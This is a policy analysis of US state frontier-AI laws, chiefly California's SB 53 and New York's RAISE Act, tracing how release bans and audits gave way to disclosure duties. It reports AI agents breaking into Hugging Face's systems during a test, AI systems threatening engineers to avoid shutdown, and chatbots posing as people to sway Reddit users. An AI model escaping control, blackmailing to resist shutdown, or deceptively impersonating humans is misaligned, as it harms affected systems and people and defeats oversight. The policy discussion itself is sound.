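Lawmakers cite the most distressing evidence in bills about children. California's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have kept "companion" chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship with the user, away from children unless the chatbots met safety conditions. The conditions included not being foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with a child. In the bill's findings, lawmakers described recent suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots and blamed deliberate "design choices by companies", according to the legal news site Mondaq. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also raised reports of such suicides in a letter to OpenAI's board.

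Unlike the scenarios behind SB 53, these deaths happened. Their cause is harder to establish, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot may already be in danger. The findings treated the chatbots' design as a direct cause, which the order of events cannot prove. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 and on the same day signed SB 243, a milder law that relies largely on notices, published procedures and reports.

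As examples of deepfakes and fraud, the California committee cited a criminal investigation in New Hampshire into phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and financial scams that used cloned voices. It also described a secret experiment on the discussion site Reddit, in which researchers used chatbots posing as people to try to change users' minds. One chatbot claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement.

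The committee used some of this evidence carelessly. It wrote that chatbots "make up 50% of all internet activity", but its source was a Forbes article about bots, a much wider category that includes the programs search engines use to index websites. The mistake does not affect the case for SB 53, which has no rules on persuasion, but it suggests that nobody checked every claim in the analysis closely.

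The committee said much less about discrimination, personal data, copyright and jobs, although it counted all of them as harms that had already occurred. It did not name anyone treated unfairly by a biased system or estimate how many jobs AI had eliminated. Lawmakers needed such evidence less because SB 53 was not meant to deal with these harms.

Politicians nevertheless mentioned jobs when they promoted the frontier laws. Gounardes's releases quote a warning in the International AI Safety Report about "large-scale labour market impacts". In *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, Emanuel Chris Welch, the speaker of the Illinois House, says that AI will have a profound effect "on our work, on our health, on our democracy". Neither New York's nor Illinois's frontier law requires a developer to estimate how many jobs its models might replace. Surveys show that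 jobs are among the public's main worries, which may be why politicians brought them up.

### How each harm shaped the disclosure duty

Lawmakers required different disclosures for different harms. The table gives examples and the stage each measure has reached.

| Harm | What must be disclosed | Who receives it | Example and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | The public; a state agency | California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026; New York's and Illinois's laws start on 1 January 2027 |
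| Use of personal and copyrighted data | A summary of the data used to train a model | The public | California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Deepfakes and other deception | A label on AI-made content, or data recording its origin | People who see or hear the content | New York's law on synthetic media, enacted in 2025; a separate New York bill on origin data, introduced in 2025 |
| Discrimination | Impact assessments and other records of how a system affects people | Depends on the bill | Bills introduced in New York and Iowa in 2025 |
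| Self-harm | A notice that the chatbot is not human; procedures for handling talk of suicide; yearly reports | Users; the public; a state health office | California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, with reports due from 1 July 2027 |

Authors and photographers cannot easily tell whether a developer trained a model on their work. AB 2013 therefore requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. An author who learns this can object or sue, but only after the developer has used the data.

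Labels are needed because a person who receives a faked video needs to know it is fake while watching it, and a report on the developer's website would not help. A New York bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, would require generative AI providers to attach a record of where content came from, according to MultiState. By the end of 2025, New York had also enacted rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

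Discrimination often depends on how an organization uses a system. A model that drafts letters harmlessly might be unfair when it ranks job applicants. An Iowa bill therefore covered both developers and the businesses that use their systems. It would have required reasonable care against discrimination, along with documentation and disclosures. In May 2025, a New York State Senate list of bills included both the RAISE Act and a bill that would make businesses assess the impact of the AI they use.

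SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to disclose information to both users and officials. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish its procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, it must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services, which could help officials see how common suicidal thoughts are among users.

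Lawmakers proposed measures other than disclosure for some harms. Several Minnesota bills introduced in 2025 would have prohibited websites and apps from offering tools that turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. A label would do little for the person pictured, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake. On jobs, one New York bill would have made productions that replace employees with AI ineligible for the state's film tax credits.

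Labels and chatbot notices warn people, who can then protect themselves, for example by ignoring a fake video. Reading a developer's published safety framework cannot protect a person from an engineered epidemic. The framework can reduce that danger only if someone else, such as an official or the developer, acts on it.

### Why the frontier laws leave out other harms

The California committee defended the narrow scope with the idea of marginal risk, which it took from Newsom's expert group. The group had advised policymakers to ask what danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technology, such as search engines. The committee wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making one. It also argued that large cyberattacks once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas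 a model can write malicious code and find weaknesses without much help.

This argument explains why the law covers weapons and cyberattacks, but not fully why it leaves out other harms. Search engines also could not produce cheap, convincing voice clones, but the law's high threshold of deaths or financial losses excludes voice cloning. Lawmakers chose that threshold so that, in the committee's words, "only the most dire situations are captured".

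Another reason is that most state AI bills regulate the organizations that use AI, while the frontier laws regulate the companies that build the largest models. One bill covering both would have needed two sets of duties and given more industries a reason to oppose it. In the memo accompanying his bill, Bores wrote that it "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". He agreed that other harms mattered but wanted separate legislation for them.

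Critics replied that this was the wrong priority. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, supported efforts to hold large developers accountable, but she objected in Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* that defining critical harm only by the worst outcomes overlooks the harm AI is already doing. Her examples were workers under surveillance, injuries at workplaces where software sets the pace, and data centers that strain local power supplies. The committee's own analysis supports her objection, since it listed environmental damage and displaced workers among the harms that had already occurred.

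Some industry groups also wanted lawmakers to focus on demonstrated harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed SB 53, telling the committee that it would make companies spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". It did not ask the committee to add those harms to the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the bill amended. They argued that criminals could already use ordinary computers to cause deaths and heavy losses, for instance through ransomware, and that a small, specialized model could be more dangerous than a large one. The drug-design experiment supports their point about small models.

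The sponsors mainly answered that governments cannot wait for proof of a catastrophe. Bengio and his colleagues described this as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but by the time stronger evidence arrives it may be too late to reduce the risk. Newsom accepted this reasoning even when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and the union president Wayne Spence (2025) made a similar case by comparing AI with social media, financial markets and data privacy, where they thought governments had acted too late and ordinary people had been harmed.

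The comparison with social media is a good argument for regulating AI early, but not for starting with weapons and loss of control. Social media's harms built up gradually across many users, much like the harms to children that the frontier laws exclude.

The argument from irreversible harm is stronger. An unnecessary rule would make a few very large companies spend money on paperwork, while the lack of a necessary one could lead to many deaths, which no later law could reverse. By contrast, if a biased system rejects a job applicant, the applicant can sometimes appeal or sue, and lawmakers can learn from the first cases. But this reasoning also weakens the sponsors' case for relying on publication and incident reports. These do not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, so relying on them makes less sense the worse and less reversible the harm is.

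Brennan's criticism is most persuasive where the separate bills fail. Lawmakers can reasonably leave chatbots out of SB 53 if another law protects children who use them. California passed such a law, but the governor vetoed a stricter one. A narrow frontier law doesn't prevent lawmakers from addressing discrimination or job losses, but it can let them claim to have regulated AI when they have covered only a small part of the harms people experience.

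### The sponsors' statement after the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The three legislators behind the laws had warned about this kind of incident, and they responded together on 4 September. Scott Wiener wrote California's law, Bores worked on New York's and Daniel Didech wrote Illinois's. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they called the agents' behavior "alarming" and "a warning shot to us all". They warned that much of the digital infrastructure society depends on was at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue.

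This was stronger evidence than the sponsors had in 2025, because the agents had attacked a real company. The incident still fell far short of the laws' definition of a catastrophe. It supports the claim that developers can lose control of their systems, but it does not show whether losing control could kill large numbers of people.

The three legislators called on the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with independent outsiders to verify it, rather than asking for more disclosure. They said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The disclosure laws they had sponsored do not limit how quickly a company develops its models, so they were in effect admitting that those laws were not enough for the danger they now saw.

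### Stated reasons and actual motives

Lawmakers' public statements are imperfect evidence of why they acted. Sponsors, especially in press releases, choose arguments to persuade colleagues, governors and voters, and may leave out reasons that sound less noble, such as wanting to be first or having made a deal with a company.

As his bill advanced, Bores began to describe the danger as more immediate. Early in 2025, when the bill was still a draft, he told MIT Technology Review, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now". By November, when he wanted Governor Hochul to sign it, he and Spence wrote that AI was "already capable of causing real harm", and that in experiments AI systems often threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. New evidence could explain the change, since OpenAI's warning about biology and Anthropic's blackmail experiment both appeared in the months between.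 But he also had more reason by then to make the danger sound immediate, and his public statements fit both explanations.

Most legislators did not explain their votes. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, but its members may have had different reasons. Some may have feared biological weapons, while others may have wanted to be seen doing something about AI. According to Capitol News Illinois, Didech spoke of "the most catastrophic risks", but legislators also hoped to advance a national standard in the absence of a federal one. That aim would be a reason to copy California's law, whatever they thought of the harms it lists.

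Copying also makes agreement between states less informative. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, begins its findings with a sentence about AI's potential to "catalyze innovation" that is almost identical to one in California's law. When lawmakers in several states cite the same dangers in the same words, they may be reusing a text instead of reaching the same judgment independently.

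A lawmaker's stated reason for a law is more believable when the law's duties address it. Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control appear in the definitions that determine what developers must assess and report, so these concerns probably influenced the people who wrote the laws. Job losses appear in speeches and press releases, but no duty addresses them. Even the concerns that match a duty don't by themselves explain why lawmakers chose disclosure, because the same fears had led Wiener to propose much stricter rules in SB 1047.

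## How safety duties became disclosure duties

California's legislature voted in 2024 to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous AI models, and New York's did the same in 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, and Governor Hochul signed New York's only after legislators agreed to rewrite it without the ban. Under the laws that followed, companies must describe their precautions but can largely decide how cautious to be. The successive drafts show when each safety duty was removed and, in some cases, who had objected to it.

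### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, summarizes the bill. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut down the whole system. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not have released it.

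Developers would have had to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set standards for the audits, issued guidance and updated the list of models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model.

If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offenses. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

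SB 1047 also contained disclosure duties. Developers would have published redacted records, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full versions. These records would have helped the state enforce separate safety duties, whereas under the later laws the state mostly enforces disclosure itself.

Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported SB 1047, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*.

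### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that California had to adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". He also rejected the view that only the federal government could regulate AI risks, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards whether people used a model for basic tasks or critical decisions. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

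Of the objections in Newsom's veto message, only the demand for evidence points towards disclosure. He could have addressed his concerns about small, dangerous models and risky uses by asking for a law that selected models by what they could do or set rules for those uses. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does neither. Like the bill he vetoed, it selects models by computing power, and it exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. His objection about false security therefore applies to it at least as strongly. A simpler explanation for his change of mind is that SB 53 imposed much lighter duties on companies. He had also warned in the message against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which a ban on releases threatens far more than a duty to publish does.

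### The evidence dilemma and the working group

SB 1047 risked acting too early, while vetoing it and doing nothing further would have risked waiting too long, the kind of tradeoff that Bengio and his colleagues called the "evidence dilemma."

Newsom responded in September 2024 by convening the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group was to develop "workable guardrails" based on the kind of analysis Newsom had found missing from SB 1047, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final report on 17 June. In those three months, they wrote, evidence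 had grown that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that developers might lose control of their models.

The group recommended "trust, but verify". Developers would disclose how they assess and limit risks, and report serious incidents, because they hold most of the evidence that lawmakers lack. If the risks prove large, the state would find out sooner and could pass stricter rules, while companies would only have done some unnecessary paperwork if the risks prove small. The approach depends on the danger growing slowly enough for a legislature to react. Bengio and his colleagues had warned of "sudden leaps" in what AI can do, and a report that arrives after such a leap may be too late.

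The group did not think disclosure alone was enough. It called third-party assessment "essential", because developers do not fully understand their own technology and the public needs judgments from people without a commercial stake. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct, even when the conduct breaks no law. It warned against using size to decide which companies to regulate, because a small company could build a powerful and risky model. The group did not endorse any particular bill.

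### SB 53 between July and September 2025

When the California Senate first passed SB 53, by 37 votes to 0, the bill was mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report.

On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed further amendments with him. Most made the bill stricter. They added yearly audits from 2030, a scale of penalties and a 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities of imminent danger, and they lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Another amendment limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million, to spare startups.

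Legislators then removed or weakened many of the duties. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. The table compares the July bill, including the committee's amendments, with the September text.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
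|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that create a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
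| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
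| A model reaching one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Detail required in the safety framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General, within limits | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Dropping the audits was the largest change. In July the committee had compared developers without independent oversight to students who grade their own exams. It had already delayed the audits until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors, so a shortage in 2025 was a weak reason to drop them altogether.

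The rule on shutting a model down disappeared in stages. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The July version of SB 53 would only have required them to say whether they could, and the topics listed in the September text do not include shutdown. The ban on dangerous releases weakened in a similar way. The July version would have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing each model and the limits of the tests it relied on. The September text required only a summary of the tests and their results.

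The July incident rules would have given the state more warning. It would have heard about stolen model weights even if the thief did not use them for months, and about a model that could help make a weapon before the model hurt anyone. The September text removed these warnings and excluded financial harm from the rule on loss of control. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys a company's records, that rule does not apply, because nobody has suffered bodily injury. The exclusion became important after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

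Outside testers also lost protection. The committee pointed out in September that contractors working as auditors or "red-teamers", who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, would no longer count as whistleblowers. These testers may be the most likely to find problems that a developer would rather not disclose.

The September text cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but this lowered the limit only for the worst repeat violations. The July limit for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For minor, unknowing violations such as a late report, the July limit was $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct the mistake before paying anything. The September text has no such grace period and allows penalties of up to $1 million, depending on severity, so a company could in principle pay more for a minor violation than under the July bill.

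Legislators strengthened the text in two other places. They explicitly required large developers to comply with their own frameworks and extended the basic reporting duties to developers with little revenue, whom the July bill had left out entirely.

In July, the committee's staff wrote that SB 53 contained "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group. In September, after the bill had been weakened, they wrote that it contained "some" of the group's recommendations. The group had argued for both disclosure and outside verification. The bill still required disclosure, but it no longer included the one provision that would have made verification compulsory.

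### The objections and the replies

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations sent legislators a letter about the draft of 8 July. They asked for less detail in the published documents, permission to use existing model cards, and limits on the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. In the September text, legislators agreed to the first two requests and removed the Attorney General's power altogether. The associations also objected to classing contractors as employees in the whistleblower provisions, but suggested the term "covered person" so that the bill could still protect them. Legislators went further and dropped contractors. The associations wanted the ban on false statements to require intent, but legislators instead exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators refused the associations' request for at least 60 days to correct violations.

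This overlap suggests that the associations influenced the text, although others may have asked for the same changes. The committee attributed the cuts to opposition in general and did not say who requested each one. The letter also does not show who wanted the audits removed, because the associations were discussing an earlier draft, written before the committee added the audits.

The associations warned of "substantial compliance costs", and the Chamber of Progress said that developers would have to do an impractical amount of planning for every conceivable misuse. Neither they nor the committee estimated the cost in dollars. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, replied that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

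The revenue threshold mattered more than the total cost. Suppose a developer needed ten more employees to comply, at $400,000 each per year. That $4 million would be 4% of revenue for a company at the July threshold of $100 million, but 0.8% at the September threshold of $500 million. Raising the threshold was therefore a reasonable answer to the worry about startups, even if nobody knew the actual cost.

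Industry groups made opposite complaints about small firms. The Chamber of Progress said that the bill would burden startups. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that it wrongly left out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential and potentially risky model. Legislators could not satisfy both, and they raised the revenue threshold, which helped startups but widened the gap in coverage and also went against the working group's advice. The sponsors preferred to begin with the few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, though the bill's July findings stated that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

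The Chamber of Progress also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. That figure was in SB 1047 but not in the July draft of SB 53, so some of the group's criticism may have been left over from the debate over SB 1047.

The Chamber of Progress argued that a company might face an investigation over what its model could enable, even if the model had done no damage. It considered loss of human control too abstract to regulate without clear technical criteria, and warned that companies might move their work out of California. The Secure AI Project answered that developers themselves had warned of these risks, and that one purpose of the bill was to "gather more evidence" about them. This reply works well for a disclosure law, but it would have been less convincing for SB 1047, under which a company might have had to hold back a product because of a risk nobody had yet demonstrated.

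The industry's best argument against publication was about security. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing a detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. The working group had also advised care with specific vulnerabilities. Wiener's July draft already allowed companies to redact such details, but the associations wanted the law to require less detail to begin with. Security is a good reason to keep some technical information from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold every assessment of internal use, since a developer could have published its general conclusions and removed anything useful to an attacker. Even after legislators made these assessments confidential, the associations said that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal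 the summaries from the state.

The concessions did not win over most opponents. In September the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce and its allies still wanted changes, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, the company praised the use of "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety work and publish less.

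### New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic also said that it would have preferred one federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. California's legislators tried to limit such differences by barring cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and by allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. New York could therefore still adopt very different rules, and its legislature had just voted to do so.

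The RAISE Act became a disclosure law in two steps. Senator Gounardes introduced it in March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025, introduced version), and legislators removed several provisions before passing it in June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025, final print). Governor Hochul then negotiated the changes that became law in March 2026.

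| Provision | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | No | No |
| Large developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Same | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
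| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of that computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

New York's legislators dropped the audits and whistleblower protections from the bill themselves, six months before final negotiations with the governor. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendments removed both, but neither is in the text that legislators passed. The California committee made a similar mistake in July 2025, when it linked to an earlier version of the New York bill and cited its audit requirement as a reason to add one to SB 53.

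The legislators' change to the penalties helped the companies that spent the most on computing power. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing power for frontier models would have faced a maximum penalty of $50 million for a first violation under the March bill, and $10 million under the June version. For a company that had spent less than $200 million, the maximum was higher under the June version.

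The June bill still contained safety duties. It would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Its definition of a safety incident included the theft of model weights and the failure of important controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

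Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticized its "broad compliance obligations" for lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, and MultiState describes the final version as a compromise between her and Assemblymember Bores. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost the ban on dangerous releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

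Hochul had a point that the June bill was vague. It did not say how much risk was "unreasonable", so a developer could not be certain whether it was allowed to release a model. But legislators could have defined the term or let a regulator define it, and the amendments did give a state office the power to write rules. The amendments still removed the ban, so vagueness cannot be the whole reason, and the wish to match California's law probably mattered more.

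In both states, a majority of legislators had been willing to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, but the governors were not. The legislators themselves dropped independent audits, in New York without waiting for the governor and in California before SB 53 reached Newsom's desk. Newsom had already vetoed one bill that required audits, so California's legislators may have been anticipating his objections as well as responding to the industry's.

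## Why publishing safety protocols might make AI safer

A published safety framework can make AI safer only if somebody acts on it. An outside researcher might find a mistake in the developer's tests, or the Attorney General might sue over a broken promise. The developer might take more care because it expects competitors and journalists to read the framework. Each of these depends on something a duty to publish does not provide, such as access to the model or a reader with the power to respond.

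### The working group's reasoning

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, makes the fullest case for disclosure. It treats transparency as a means to accountability, but one that is "often insufficient" without independent checks.

The group argued partly from history. In the 1950s, independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. The companies nevertheless paid for work that made the question look unsettled. Researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries, companies knew things that lawmakers needed to know. The group thought the same could happen in AI, though it said it was not accusing AI developers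 of the same motives.

These examples support outside checks more than publication, and the group drew the same lesson. The US Surgeon General publicly confirmed the link between smoking and cancer in 1964, and the first federal rule, two years later, required only a mild warning on cigarette packs. People could read the main facts by then, but companies kept disputing them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) apply the working group's "trust, but verify" approach to SB 53. Under this approach, developers design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims. Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the working group's, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, contributed to both and now works at Anthropic, so the report is not an independent assessment of the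 approach. Even so, Ziosi and her colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Finding flaws and enforcing promises

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. A biologist could point out that such questions do not show whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work, and the developer could add a better test before its next release. This works if the framework is detailed enough to criticize, a competent person reads it, and the developer responds.

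Bommasani and colleagues favored publication over private filing partly because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice the harm a technology does. Outside evaluators also outnumber a company's own staff and are more varied. What they find in one model may help other developers, because a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others.

However, an evaluator usually has to test the model to confirm a suspected flaw. Many developers' terms of service forbid safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Publishing a framework does not give them legal protection, which more than 350 researchers and advocates requested for this work in a March 2024 letter.

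Publication also limits how much detail outsiders get. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release about SB 53 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasts the bill with the EU's rules, under which companies send their safety plans privately to an agency. California's documents are "more high level", but anyone can read them. Many people can therefore look for flaws, but the most important flaws may be in details that only European officials see.

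Enforcement can work even if few people read a developer's published framework, because the Attorney General can compare what the developer promised with what it did. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over a breach of the Act's disclosure duties, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Enforcing those duties therefore depends on the Attorney General's office finding out about the breach.

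*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General would have to rely on press reports, employee tips and suspicion. This is a serious weakness because many promises in a framework concern work inside the company. An outsider can see that a developer released a model, but not whether it first ran every test it had promised.

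The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $5 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model two weeks earlier, and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $200,000. A developer that considered only these amounts would skip the test. It might still keep its promise to protect its reputation, but then the prospect of a public reaction would be deterring it more than the fine.

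### Comparing firms

That reaction could also lead firms to compete on safety. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if developers disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because a firm with weaker precautions would stand out. Customers could avoid it, investors could ask about its legal risks, and rivals could advertise their own safety records.

If safety attracts customers, though, careful firms should publish their safety protocols even if no law requires it. *Good news and bad news* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrated the idea with boxes of apples. If a seller says only that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven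 would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Honest sellers therefore do best by telling the whole truth. Economists call this argument unravelling, because sellers give up their silence one at a time.

Suppose five AI firms have safety levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and outsiders reward each firm according to the level they think it has. If a firm doesn't disclose its level, outsiders assume it has the average level of all the firms that don't disclose.

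Suppose five AI firms have safety levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and disclosure is free and truthful. Before any firm discloses, outsiders assume each firm is at the average, 50, so the firms at 70 and 90 gain by disclosing. The average of the three silent firms is then 30, so the firm at 50 gains by disclosing too. This lowers the average to 20, and the firm at 30 discloses. Only the firm at 10 stays silent, and outsiders can work out its level because no other firm is left.

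Now suppose that disclosing costs 25, counting staff time, legal advice and secrets that rivals might use. The firm at 90 still discloses, because it keeps 65, which is more than 50. The average of the silent firms then falls to 40. The firm at 70 would keep 45 by disclosing, which is more than 40, so it also discloses, and the average falls to 30. The firm at 50 would keep only 25, which is less than 30, so it stays silent, as do the firms at 10 and 30. The table shows the results for other costs.

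| Cost of disclosing | Firms that disclose | How outsiders rate each silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 30, 50, 70 and 90 | 10 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 50, 70 and 90 | 20 |
| Between 20 and 30 | 70 and 90 | 30 |
| Between 30 and 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Above 40 | None | 50 |

When disclosure is free, a mandate adds almost nothing, since outsiders can already identify the worst firm. When disclosure costs 25, a mandate gives the firm at 10 a reason to improve. Without one, outsiders rate that firm 30, and they would still rate it 30 if it raised its actual level to 30, because they could not see the improvement. If a mandate makes firms disclose truthfully, the same improvement raises the firm's rating from 10 to 30. The three firms that would otherwise have stayed silent pay a total of 75 to disclose, so the mandate is worthwhile only if the improvements are worth more than that.

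Customers may reward safety less generously than the example assumes. If a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be customers of the company that made it, so a business choosing a model for its help desk has little reason to pay more for protection against that risk. Suppose customers value each point of safety only a tenth as much. The firm at 90 would then gain only 4 by separating itself from an average of 50, and would not pay 25 for that. Weak demand for safety makes voluntary disclosure less likely, which is an argument for a mandate. But it also makes a race to the top less likely after a mandate, because customers who learn that a firm is careless may buy from it anyway.

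A mandate requires companies to disclose, but it does not make their statements true. Grossman assumed that sellers never lie and that anyone can check their claims afterward at no cost, and he distinguished laws that require disclosure from laws against lying. SB 53 requires disclosure and bans false statements, but the ban deters a company only if somebody can show that a statement was false. If the firm at 10 can claim to be at 90 and nobody can check, outsiders learn nothing from the claim.

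### Employees and courts

Employees can check some claims that outsiders cannot. An engineer may know that the company released a model before its safety team finished the promised tests. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that such a release could be dangerous and break company policy without breaking any law, while many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the engineer can now report a violation without having to prove that the release was dangerous.

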